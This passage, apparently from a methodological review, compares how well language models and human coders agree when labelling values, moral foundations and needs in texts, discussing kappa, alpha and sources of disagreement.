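Using broader value groups doesn't help when coders see different motives in the same argument. *Will Annotators Disagree?* describes an argument from the ValueEval data that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One coder linked it to universalism, perhaps because more parties give more people a chance, and another linked it to achievement and personal security. Those values lie in different parts of Schwartz's circle, so the two coders would still disagree if the codebook had only four broad groups.

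Coders don't always agree more on broader questions. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, kappa was 0.32 for whether a tweet was nonmoral, lower than for loyalty, authority or fairness. Loyalty has typical examples, but there is no obvious boundary between moral and nonmoral tweets. Hoover and colleagues also found that coders agreed sufficiently on whether a moral concern was present but much less on which one was dominant. This is a good reason to avoid codebooks that allow only one value per text.

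Very broad categories are also less informative. At the top level of Kiesel and colleagues' hierarchy, every value has either a personal or a social focus, and most arguments receive both labels. Coders could agree on nearly every text at that level without learning much about what people value.

### Disagreement as noise

Kiesel and colleagues mostly treat disagreement as error. They attribute it to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once and say that coders sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They suggest training future coders on the arguments that caused the most disagreement. To produce one answer per argument, they used MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each coder is and weights their answers accordingly.

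Coder error plausibly explains much of the disagreement. Coders answered 54 questions about each argument in under three minutes on average, and anyone working that fast will make mistakes. Misreading a code such as "autonomy" doesn't reflect a different perspective on the value. But MACE estimates each coder's reliability from the pattern of agreement between coders, so it can give a low score to someone who consistently notices a value that the others miss, much as it would to someone careless.

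### Disagreement as interpretation

The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that the idea of a single correct label is a myth, and that disagreement carries information about the text, the categories and the coders. Researchers who call themselves perspectivists keep each person's labels and try to model them. Hoover and colleagues take a similar view of moral content. Early on, they talked with their coders about disagreements, but argue that coder training should "stop short of fabricating agreement" because there is no objective standard for checking who is right.

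In the Twitter data, knowing who coded a text helps predict its label, which would not happen if disagreement were only random error. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, to predict individual labels with and without information about the coder. Without it, the average F1 was 0.63. Adding three numbers per coder, for their general tendency to choose the virtue, the vice or neither, raised the average F1 to 0.67. A version that also learned how each coder responds to different kinds of text reached 0.73.

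Much of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but some of it may not be moral. The three-number version captures little more than how readily each coder applies a code, and a clearer rule could probably narrow those differences. The larger gain is better evidence that coders' interpretations differ. However, many coders never labelled the same tweets, so the model may also have used a coder's identity as a clue to a tweet's subject.

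Disagreement also clusters on particular texts. *Will Annotators Disagree?* used data from four ValueEval coders on eight common values to train models to predict, from the argument alone, whether the coders would disagree about a value. The best model had an F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Such a model can flag arguments that need more coders, but its accuracy doesn't show that every reading is defensible, since careless coders are also more likely to make mistakes on texts where a value is at least plausible.

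Ren and colleagues found the lowest alphas for authority, loyalty and purity, and think these foundations are more ambiguous. There are at least two other explanations. One is that coders used these codes less often than care and fairness, and rare codes tend to have lower alphas. Another is that the coders cared less about these foundations. On a moral questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, Hoover and colleagues' coders averaged 3.7 for care but only 1.5 for purity, and 10 of the 13 leaned liberal. A team with more religious conservatives might have recognised purity more consistently, or disagreed about it even more.

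Testing this requires data about the coders. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a newer multilingual moral-foundations dataset, recorded its five trained coders' politics, religion and moral questionnaire scores, but five people are far too few to separate the effects of each. Age and gender may be poor substitutes for these measures, since *That is Unacceptable* found no significant relationship between its coders' demographic traits and their moral profiles.

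### What a model is asked to match

Suppose 60% of qualified coders would see universalism in a certain rationale. If a team picks three coders at random and takes a majority vote, the label will be "present" about 65% of the time. A model that always answers "present" will therefore be marked wrong on about a third of texts like this one, solely because of which coders were picked.

If the 40% are making mistakes, the remedy is to add coders or train them better. With 101 coders, the majority label would be "present" about 98% of the time, and the model's score would reflect its accuracy. But if the 40% have a defensible reading, a larger team only measures the majority view more precisely. The 60/40 split is then a better target than the majority label, because a model that answers "present" with complete confidence matches the label but is wrong about the split.

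Existing labels often hide such splits. Hoover and colleagues counted a code as the majority label if at least half of the coders chose it. In their set of election tweets, 2,979 of these labels came from an even number of coders, and 61% of those were ties. A model that disagreed with one of the tied labels would have agreed with half of the human coders.

Ren and colleagues' most detailed model was the best at predicting individual coders but clearly worse than ordinary BERT at predicting merged labels. They attribute this partly to averaging predictions for all the coders, including many who had never seen tweets on the subject.

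Researchers can keep every coder's labels instead of deciding in advance which disagreements are errors. They can then revise the codebook where its wording caused disagreement and have the same people code a new sample. If coders who understand the rules and can each explain their choice still disagree, a single "correct" label is a poor test of a model.

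## How closely do models match human coders on statements of value?

In the most direct test on value rationales about AI, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. They found that a model agreed with a human coder about as well as two people agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was high. Tests on other statements of value show that results depend heavily on the task. Models are fairly good at identifying which values a text contains, but noticeably worse at judging which matters most.

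### The PRISM answers

One researcher read all 1,500 answers, which average 40 words, and coded 400 of them freely to learn the material. That researcher and a model then each coded the full set with the codebook adapted from ValueCompass, and a second person independently coded a 10% sample. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale calculated Cohen's kappa for each value and took a weighted average, because some values appear far more often than others. On the sample, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the model. On the full set, it was 0.51 between the first researcher and the model.

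The gap between 0.49 and 0.55 is too small to show that the model is the better coder, since the sample has only about 150 answers and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The two people also disagreed because they consistently interpreted certain codes differently, notably customisation and the code that combines helpfulness, friendship and love. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale expect that developing the codebook together and discussing it would have raised the coders' agreement, so the human benchmark was fairly low.

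The order of the work may also have raised the model's agreement with the human coders. The first researcher saw the model's codes before doing the full coding pass, and reports becoming more sensitive to requests for obedience as a result. Any influence the researcher didn't notice would also have moved their codes closer to the model's. This could have lowered the agreement between the two people, since the second coder never saw the model's output. The second coder's agreement with the model would therefore be the best measure, but the paper gives only one human–model kappa for the sample, without specifying which person it refers to.

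These averages mostly reflect agreement on common values. Of the 51 codes in the results, 28 came up in 12 or fewer of the 1,500 answers, so a sample of 150 would contain about one example of each at most. If each value is weighted by how often it came up, the ten most requested values make up about two-thirds of the average. The overall kappa would hardly change whether the model was very good or very bad at recognising requests for rare values such as humility or wisdom.

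The human and model codes also produced similar lists of popular values, with nine of the top ten in common. But the model assigned codes more freely, so its counts were higher. Truthfulness's rank as the most common request probably doesn't depend much on who did the coding, but the percentage of people who ask for it does. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's figure of 49% comes from the human codes.

### Finding which values are present

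The highest agreement comes from van der Veek (2026), *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It used 20 conversations in which a chatbot got people to reflect on their values when making decisions about public safety. Two human coders identified eight values, including privacy, autonomy and trust, and their kappa for which values each conversation contained was 0.92. They settled the final codes by discussion. Three models small enough to run on a home computer reached kappas of 0.87 to 0.90 against those codes.

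The thesis also gives kappas of 0.81 to 0.85 after leaving out values that both the model and the people marked as absent. These can't be ordinary kappas, because with yes-or-no labels, kappa can't be above zero once those cases are removed. The figures for all decisions are therefore the ones to use.

The agreement scores in van der Veek's study are high partly because the task was easy. The chatbot's job was to get people talking about values, participants often named them outright, and the prompt defined four of the eight values. Coding a PRISM answer such as "leave the decision to the human" requires more inference. Van der Veek acknowledges that the results might not carry over to texts where values are implicit.

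When people don't name their values, two models can differ widely on whether a value is present. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a multilingual study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9% of the human-written morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. But both models ranked the values in the same order by how much more often each appeared in model-written morals than in human-written ones. As with PRISM, comparisons between values were more reliable than the percentages themselves.

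The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate the expression of 19 Schwartz values in 5,211 social media posts. People's ratings agreed little with one another, and an off-the-shelf GPT model's ratings agreed with them even less. But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used 4,503 posts from the same project and measured how far ratings fell from the consensus. The typical error was 1.45 points for its model and 1.74 for a human rater, so the paper concluded that the model was at least as good as the average person.

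Different prompts may explain part of this, but a single model could also produce both results. If two people rate a post 0 for humility and two others rate it 6, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but is three points away from every person. Low error against the average is useful to someone who wants the average, but it doesn't show that the model rates posts as any one person would.

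Epstein and colleagues also built a version that adjusts its predictions to each rater using a few of that person's own ratings. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did. Much of the disagreement between raters must therefore have been consistent within each person, and a model coder that gives everyone the same answer cannot match it.

### Choosing and ranking the main values

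Long interviews are a harder test, because people talk about many things and rarely name a value. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 two-hour interviews with residents of China about their hopes, their anxieties and the social issues facing their families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, independently picked the most prominent of Schwartz's 58 specific values, which the team then grouped into the ten basic ones. A majority vote decided the top three values for each interview. Agreement among the experts was low, with an alpha of 0.389.

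Kostina and colleagues gave four open models the same task, using four prompt styles and providing each interview either whole or in segments. They scored the overlap between the top three values with F1 and Jaccard similarity. They scored the order with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares two ranked lists and gives the most weight to the top places. For the human benchmark, they compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five.

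| Coder | F1 | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual expert | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8 billion) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An F1 of 0.57 means that Qwen3 got about 1.7 of the three values right on average. Picking three of the ten values at random would get 0.9 right on average, for an F1 of 0.30, so the small DeepSeek model did worse than guessing. Qwen3 did nearly as well as the experts at identifying which values mattered but much worse at ranking them. This gap would be weak evidence on its own, because there were only 12 interviews and RBO scores varied a lot between experts. All four models are also much weaker than the best ones now available.

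The Delft thesis found the same gap with different texts and models. Van der Veek left out values that both coders considered absent. When ranking the remaining values in a conversation, the two human coders had a weighted kappa of 0.82, while the models had 0.54 to 0.57 against the final human ranking. When rating each value's importance from 1 to 5, the human coders had 0.86 and the models 0.47 to 0.51. Including the absent values would have raised the models' kappa for ranking to between 0.84 and 0.86, mostly through agreement on values that nobody had mentioned.

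The thesis suggests that models recognise a value from keywords but lack the understanding needed to rank it. The models agreed with one another about the ranking (0.62 to 0.70) more than they agreed with people, so they weren't guessing. Counting keywords would produce this pattern, but so would any other habit the models share. In over 90% of cases, the models' reasons didn't contradict the human coders' reasons on whether a value was important. They more often disagreed about how important it was.

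Greater general ability didn't guarantee better rankings either. Phi-4-reasoning ranked values more like the human coders than Qwen3.6 did, even though Van der Veek had tuned the prompt on Qwen3.6, and Qwen3.6 scored 86% to Phi-4-reasoning's 67% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Twenty conversations are too few to show which model is better, but the result is a reason to test a model on the coding task before relying on its benchmark scores.

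In a larger test, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*) asked 20 models to identify the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. On average, the models' first choice matched the reference label 68% of the time, and their top three choices included it 89% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, twice as many as expected from how often each model used each label. So the models often ranked a similar value above the right one.

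Two people also coded each text. Individually, they matched the reference label 78% of the time, which was better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemma 4, at 86%. Gemma's lead is hard to interpret because the reference labels also came from models. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the texts on which two other models had agreed, about a third of those both had labelled, which excluded many ambiguous texts. Gemma's score may partly reflect its similarity to those two models. However, the people had a guide with definitions and examples, while the models had only the names of the values.

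The two people chose the same value for 62% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.58. They agreed on a value other than the reference label for only 13 of the 1,000 texts, so the labels were rarely wrong in a way both people could see. But for more than a third of the texts, at least one person chose a value other than the label. Forcing a single choice probably makes both people and models look less capable than they are.

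A model's coding can also be checked against the people whose words it codes. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared the values a model inferred from people's casual conversations with a chatbot with the same people's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire, and found a moderate correlation of about 0.58. When participants saw charts of both results without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire represented them better. The model was at a disadvantage on values that never came up in conversation, and anyone who ranks a person's values from a three-sentence rationale has the same problem.

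### Uncertainty and combinations of models

If a model's answers varied on the same values that divide experts, researchers could use that variation to decide which texts need a human reader. Kostina and colleagues tested this by comparing how much each value's codes varied between experts and between different prompts to the same model. The correlation was weak to moderate, from 0.31 for DeepSeek to 0.46 for Qwen3.

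Llama and Qwen3 varied less than the experts did, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts overall, but often on different values. A model that gives the same answer under every prompt may therefore be coding something that experts would dispute. This is a demanding comparison, because rewording a prompt is not much like asking another person with different training.

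All four models also named security more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models might be detecting something the experts missed, or might have a bias from training. Because the interviews were about people's anxieties, they could well contain more talk of security than the six experts' rankings reflect. Deciding between these explanations would require going back to the passages that led to each code.

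Combining models seemed to help. Kostina and colleagues merged the rankings of three models at a time, by majority vote or by Borda count, which gives each value points for its place in each ranking. Both methods raised F1 by about 0.10 and RBO by 0.10 to 0.11 over the average single model, but that average includes the very weak DeepSeek model. Adding the gains to the four models' mean scores gives an F1 of about 0.55, slightly below Qwen3's 0.57, and an RBO of about 0.41, above Qwen3's 0.37 but below the experts' 0.52.

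A vote among models is therefore a reasonable precaution for a team that doesn't know which model is best, and it may improve the ranking a little. But it can't remove an error that most of the models share, such as naming security too often.

### Judging direction

A model coder also has to tell whether a person wants a value or rejects it, and few studies test this separately. The PRISM codes include direction but hardly test it, because most of the values are so one-sided that a coder who assumed the usual direction for each would almost always be right. All 729 mentions of truthfulness were positive, and 265 of the 282 mentions of an AI that influences its users were negative.

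Human-likeness is a better test, since 131 people asked for it, 76 rejected it and 22 gave mixed or unclear answers. The code for guardrails and social norms is too, with 106 people in favour and 38 against. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report separate kappas for these two codes, although a mistake in direction would matter most there because it would, for example, record an opponent of human-like AI as a supporter.

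In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini identifies which Schwartz values are present, then GPT-4.1 scores the stance towards each as −1, 0 or 1. Agreement between two human coders had a kappa of 0.75 for presence alone and 0.81 when the codes included stance. (Kappa can rise with more categories because coders are less likely to agree by chance.) Agreement between the model coder and human annotators had a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples.

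The kappa of 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 in the PRISM study, but this model fell short of its human benchmark, while the PRISM model slightly exceeded its own. Clearer texts or better-trained coders could raise both the human and the model figures, so the higher kappa doesn't mean this model is the better coder.

### Inventing the categories

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first tried to have a model build a codebook with no human help. The model read the PRISM answers in sequence and used software tools to keep its own list of codes. The early codes were useful and coherent, but as the model read more answers, the codes became too broad or duplicated one another, and the model rarely corrected this. The researchers abandoned the approach and adapted an existing codebook.

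In *An AI-powered research assistant in the lab*, Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2026) had more success by keeping people involved. They had collected 3,183 personal goals, such as losing weight or buying a house, from 1,759 people in Colombia. GPT-4 proposed 11 categories from the whole set. All three evaluators, a mix of research assistants and models, flagged that some categories overlapped and that some were much narrower than others. Language learning, for example, was separate from education. The researchers merged two pairs of categories and broadened another, which left nine.

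GPT-4 and two research assistants then sorted 150 goals into these categories. GPT-4 sorted them five times, and the researchers kept the answers it gave at least three times. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much scores differ between items with how much they differ between coders. The ICC was 0.824. After the team wrote more detailed rules for difficult cases, it was almost the same on a new set of goals, at 0.827.

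This figure pools the two people and the model, with no separate result for the people, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was as good as a third research assistant.

Sorting goals is also easier than coding values, because the categories cover areas of life rather than the values behind the goals. "Buy a house" clearly belongs under material acquisition, whether the person wants security, status or a home for their children.

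The two studies differ in their models, texts and methods, so they can't show exactly why one attempt failed and the other worked. GPT-4 may have avoided the gradual decay in the PRISM attempt because it received all the texts at once. Human revision also mattered, since the researchers fixed problems that evaluators found in GPT-4's first version. But nobody built categories from the same goals without a model, so there is no way to check whether GPT-4's proposal led the team to overlook a category that people would have found themselves.

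### Comparing results that use different statistics

| Study | Task | Human benchmark | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Presence and direction | Average kappa 0.49 | 0.55 on the sample, 0.51 on the full set |
| van der Veek | Presence | Kappa 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| van der Veek | Ranking | Weighted kappa 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Kostina and colleagues | Top three values | F1 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.57 |
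| Kostina and colleagues | Ranking | RBO 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Single main value | 78% match with the reference label | 68% on average, 86% for the best model |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Presence and direction | Kappa 0.75 and 0.81 | About 0.62 |
| Carmona-Díaz and colleagues | Sorting goals into categories | No separate figure | ICC 0.82 to 0.83, people and model together |

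None of these studies reports Krippendorff's alpha between a model and human coders. Kostina and colleagues use alpha to measure agreement among the experts and each model's consistency across prompts, which ranges from 0.13 to 0.55. They compare models with experts using F1, Jaccard similarity and RBO. Readers can therefore use the table to compare each model with the human benchmark in the same row, but not to rank the studies or check the models against Krippendorff's thresholds.

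The choice of statistic can change the conclusion even for the same coders. In a footnote, van der Veek reports an alpha of 0.65 for the two people's rankings, just below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, but relies on the weighted kappa of 0.82, which suggests much stronger agreement. Van der Veek attributes the low alpha to the same value having different ranks in different conversations. This isn't a convincing reason to set alpha aside, because alpha, like kappa, compares the coders' labels for the same conversation.

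The PRISM study's kappa can be roughly converted to alpha. Alpha would be slightly lower than kappa because the model assigned codes more often than the human coder did. The average alpha between the model and the human coder would therefore be about 0.5 or a little less, which is below 0.667. The average alpha between the two people would also be below 0.667.

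## What do larger tests on other kinds of text show?

Most tests on statements of value use a single codebook, so they can't show why models do well on some codes and badly on others. Nakamura and colleagues compared 14 coding tasks from political science and found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The models agreed poorly with people on tasks where people agreed poorly with one another.

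### Fourteen political science tasks

Thirteen of the tasks come from articles that three leading political science journals published between 2018 and 2025. Nakamura and colleagues added one that they expected to be hard, which was to judge whether a speech at the United Nations presents climate change as a security threat. For each task, they drew 100 texts at random and asked one yes-or-no question about each. The human coders were the three authors, all doctoral students. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, to GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

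Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft one from each article and then corrected the drafts. People and models used the same codebooks, which had definitions and rules of about ten words each. The definition of moral rhetoric, for example, was "Frames politics as moral right, wrong, virtue, or transgression."

Agreement among the three people varied widely between tasks. These are seven of the 14:

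| Code | Texts | Human alpha | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from an election experiment | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about how climate action might harm the respondent | 0.75 | 93% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | United Nations speeches | 0.43 | 87% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Advice to US leaders in Cold War crises | 0.27 | 64% |
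| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

Only three of the 14 codes reached Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. For emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed no more than they would by chance. One speech that divided them thanks a colleague for running an effective campaign, which could be an emotional appeal or ordinary parliamentary courtesy. For moral rhetoric, a manifesto line about sex discrimination law was clear, but a line comparing the health system to a "highwire act" that families might fall off was ambiguous because it implies that someone has done wrong without using moral terms.

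Coders sometimes disagreed even when the subject was concrete. They were supposed to count a text as being about smoking ban enforcement only if penalties or implementation were central, not if it merely mentioned rules. They disagreed about one newspaper paragraph that mostly describes what a town's proposed ban would cover but also lists the fines. Each coder had to decide how central the fines were.

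Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks into two groups of seven by the alpha among the human coders. In the more reliable group, the human coders' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the less reliable group, the average was 0.28 among the human coders and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models.

The paper calls these levels comparable but does not define how far below the human figure a model can score and still count as comparable. A model at 0.47 is well short of 0.61, so "comparable" fits the better models more than the whole group.

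On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This could happen even if the models understood the texts no better than people did. If each person has some unusual readings, a model that gives the most common reading will agree with each of them fairly often, while they agree less with one another. The results of majority voting fit this explanation. Replacing the individual people with their majority vote raised the alpha between people and models by 0.08 on average, and doing the same for the models raised it by 0.07.

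### The same texts divide people and models

The three people all agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts. Two models chosen at random would disagree on fewer than a tenth of those texts, but on about a quarter of the rest. Similarly, in the more reliable tasks, the models matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% of the time when they didn't. If the models' errors came mainly from weaknesses that people don't share, more of them would occur on texts that people find easy.

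Specialist knowledge didn't resolve the difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues had five political scientists with relevant expertise each code 20 texts from the climate security or fiscal policy task. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were the texts on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, the same percentages as the doctoral students. These figures are rough because they come from only 40 texts, but they suggest that disagreement between models is a practical way to pick texts for human review.

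Agreement between models is a less dependable sign that a label is correct. On the texts where the models agreed most, they matched one another 99% of the time but matched the experts only 90% of the time.

Running one model repeatedly is cheaper than running several, but only some models change their labels often enough to help identify texts that people disagree on. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people disagreed on and 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%. A researcher who treated Gemma's consistent labels as certain would miss nearly all the disputed texts.

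Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, who each coded 20 texts from one task. The crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did, even though everyone in the final sample had passed attention checks. In the two tasks that the experts coded, crowd workers agreed with one another on only 60% of the labels for the texts that were easiest for the models. A model that does better than crowd workers may therefore still do worse than careful coders.

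### Rewriting one codebook

If unclear rules cause part of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the Cold War task, in which coders decide whether a piece of advice is mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. One of them wrote a fuller codebook, and the same people and models coded the texts again. Alpha among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the people. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse than before, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

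The doctoral students had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new rules, so familiarity may have contributed to the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because crowd workers randomly assigned to one version of the codebook or the other also coded better with the new one.

It is less clear which change helped. The paper describes the changes as clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the two versions in its appendix have almost the same rules, and the main addition is four example texts. So a team copying this approach should add both rules and examples.

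A separate experiment tested seven open models on 64 versions of a prompt, made by including or leaving out each of six components. Including classification rules raised agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, more than any other component. Telling the model to take on a role added about 1 point, and a definition of the topic added less than 1. These effects are small, but they suggest that time spent on the rules is more useful than time spent on other parts of the prompt.

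The coders' lack of training probably lowered the human benchmark, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, and the short, reconstructed codebooks may have lowered it further. To check, they recoded texts from three other datasets with detailed codebooks written by specialists. One task was to identify nostalgia in party manifestos. Alpha was 0.55 among the doctoral students, 0.56 among the original coders, and 0.54 between GPT-5.5 and the original coders. So the short codebooks and the choice of coders don't fully explain the low benchmark.

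The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't automatically prefer the human label when a person and a model disagree, and it proposes statistical bounds for texts with no single correct label. That conclusion is reasonable for texts that people also label differently from one another, but it is weaker when people agree with each other and the model disagrees with them, as happened in the German survey study described below.

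### The needs of refugees

Marston and colleagues report much higher agreement. The 46 "models" they tested are configurations of 20 underlying models. Each configuration chose the main need in every transcript from nine codes, such as food, education or physical safety. It did this seven times per transcript, and its most frequent choice counted as its final answer. Two experienced human coders had an alpha of 0.94, and a lead researcher settled the 5% of cases on which they disagreed.

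By Krippendorff's thresholds, 32 configurations were reliable, six were good enough for tentative conclusions and eight were unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest alpha, at 0.92, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, at 0.17.

Letting a model reason before it answered often moved it into a higher group. Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha rose from 0.65 to 0.84, and the larger Gemma 4 model's rose from 0.73 to 0.87. But more reasoning wasn't always better. GPT-5.4's alpha was 0.82 without reasoning, 0.90 at the low setting and 0.84 at the highest.

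Some alphas make the models look better than they are because the calculation leaves out unusable answers. At its high reasoning setting, o4-mini gave the correct code in 82% of runs and had an alpha of 0.89. GPT-5.4-mini at medium reasoning was correct just as often, but its alpha was 0.82. This is probably because 7% of o4-mini's answers were unusable and so were left out, while GPT-5.4-mini's errors were wrong codes, which were counted.

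When the best models were wrong, they usually chose a need that the speaker had presented as important but secondary. This resembles the results on values, where models were better at identifying which values were present than at ranking them. In other errors, models relied on keywords, as when one coded a transcript as education because it mentioned children.

The models had most trouble with needs that people tend to express indirectly. Marston and colleagues examined 14 of the reliable configurations, and physical safety caused a disproportionate share of errors in 13 of them. Six were weak at recognising discrimination. If someone described being turned away from a clinic because of who they were, these models tended to code the need as medical treatment. None of the 14 consistently used "other" well for needs outside the codebook, and they often put such needs in the nearest category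 instead.

The high alphas partly reflect the design of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts in English from outlines that specified the needs to include, so most texts had an intended answer, whereas real speakers don't fit what they say to a codebook. Claude was also among the models tested, and the study comes from KoboToolbox, which is building AI coding into its own software. Marston and colleagues disclose both facts and publish the results for all 46 configurations.

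### Reasons for taking part in a survey

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, used texts that look more like value rationales. Members of a German survey panel wrote why they took part, with separate lines for up to three reasons. Two survey researchers sorted 5,072 of these answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91, and a senior colleague settled the remaining disagreements.

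Von der Heyde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and Mistral NeMo. The prompts gave the category names alone, the names with definitions, or the names with one example each. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on answers that people had already coded. Only the fine-tuned model performed satisfactorily. No prompt style was best for every model. Without fine-tuning, the models handled some categories so much better than others that it changed how common each reason appeared to be.

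All three models date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how well current models would do. But because people agreed so closely on these answers, ambiguous texts can't explain most of the models' errors. The human coders knew the survey and its coding scheme well, while the models had only the prompt. Fine-tuning probably taught GPT-4o some of what the coders knew, but it required human-coded answers, so the model saves less labour.

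### Finding evidence for a code

*Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Bestvater, 2026) describes two experiments with AI tools that search documents and cite their sources. Pew Research Center wanted to speed up a project in which five coders spend about four months each year answering more than 30 questions about religious restrictions in 198 countries and territories. Finding the relevant text takes longer than coding it.

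In the first, from December 2024 to February 2025, Pew gave its standard sources for 2021 to Google's NotebookLM, which had to find and summarise the evidence for every codebook question for five countries, and for selected questions for eight more. In the second, in July and August 2025, Nexis+ AI searched a news database for evidence on a smaller set of questions about eight countries. Pew's coders compared the summaries with their earlier hand-coded data and checked every citation.

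These experiments test a different skill from the one needed to code value rationales. Someone coding "this one didn't lecture me" has no documents to search, and the whole task is to decide what the person meant. Pew's practice of checking citations would still be useful, because a model could quote the words it based each code on, which would make keyword errors easier to spot.

### How much carries over to value rationales

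Models did best on codes with clear boundaries, such as criticism of an opponent or a need for food. Value codes seldom have such boundaries, so the humanitarian results are not a good reason to expect agreement of 0.9 on them. The most similar codes in these tests are moral rhetoric and nostalgia, with human alphas of 0.46 and about 0.55. Human agreement was also close to 0.5 for the PRISM answers and the ValueEval arguments. Although these figures aren't strictly comparable, it is most reasonable to expect a capable model to agree with a person on value rationales about as well as a second person would, at around 0.5.

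A better codebook could raise that figure. The Cold War experiment suggests that rules for mixed cases and a few worked examples can help a lot, and the PRISM codebook has obvious places to add them, such as the boundary between "truthful" and "honest". But a codebook can't supply information missing from the text. If someone writes only that an answer was "fairer", a rule can get every coder to choose the same code, but they still won't know what the person meant.

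The choice of model matters most among weaker models. Small, old models struggled with detailed instructions, and several newer ones were unreliable unless they reasoned first. Capable models differed only modestly, and a stronger model can't agree closely with people who disagree with one another. Size also predicted performance poorly. The smaller Gemma 4 model, with reasoning on, reached 0.90 in the humanitarian test, while Mistral Large 3 came last.

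Value rationales are short, which isn't necessarily a problem. Agreement between models and people fell as texts got longer, and the survey answers about taxes, some of them a single sentence, had one of the highest alphas among human coders. But everyone in that survey answered the same question, so the coders had context for each answer. A coder reading a remark about "this one" lacks that context unless they also see the two AI answers.

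Errors will probably be more common for values that people express indirectly, such as respect, than for truthfulness, which people often ask for by name. Someone who writes "it talked to me like I was five" wants respect but doesn't name it, much as the refugees in the transcripts described being turned away without mentioning discrimination. Researchers should therefore have people check more of the texts where such indirectly expressed values might apply.

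## In which directions do model coders err?

Two model coders can make the same number of mistakes but distort a study's findings in very different ways. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from text to text, from systematic error, which consistently pushes the codes in one direction. Krippendorff's alpha counts both as disagreement and can be higher for the model with the larger systematic error.

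### Ten mistakes, two different findings

Suppose people assign the code "truthfulness" to 10 of 100 rationales. Model A also assigns it to 10 rationales, but only 5 of them are ones that people chose. Model B assigns it to all 10 that people chose and to 10 others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts coded by both people and model | 5 | 10 |
| Texts coded only by the model | 5 | 10 |
| Texts coded only by people | 5 | 0 |
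| Estimated prevalence (10% in the human codes) | 10% | 20% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Each model disagrees with the human coders on 10 texts. Model B gets the higher alpha because it uses the code more often, which raises the disagreement expected by chance from 0.18 to 0.26. A team that picked its model by alpha would choose Model B and report that twice as many people care about truthfulness as the human codes show. Model B would still be the better choice for finding texts for people to check, since it misses none of the texts the human coders marked.

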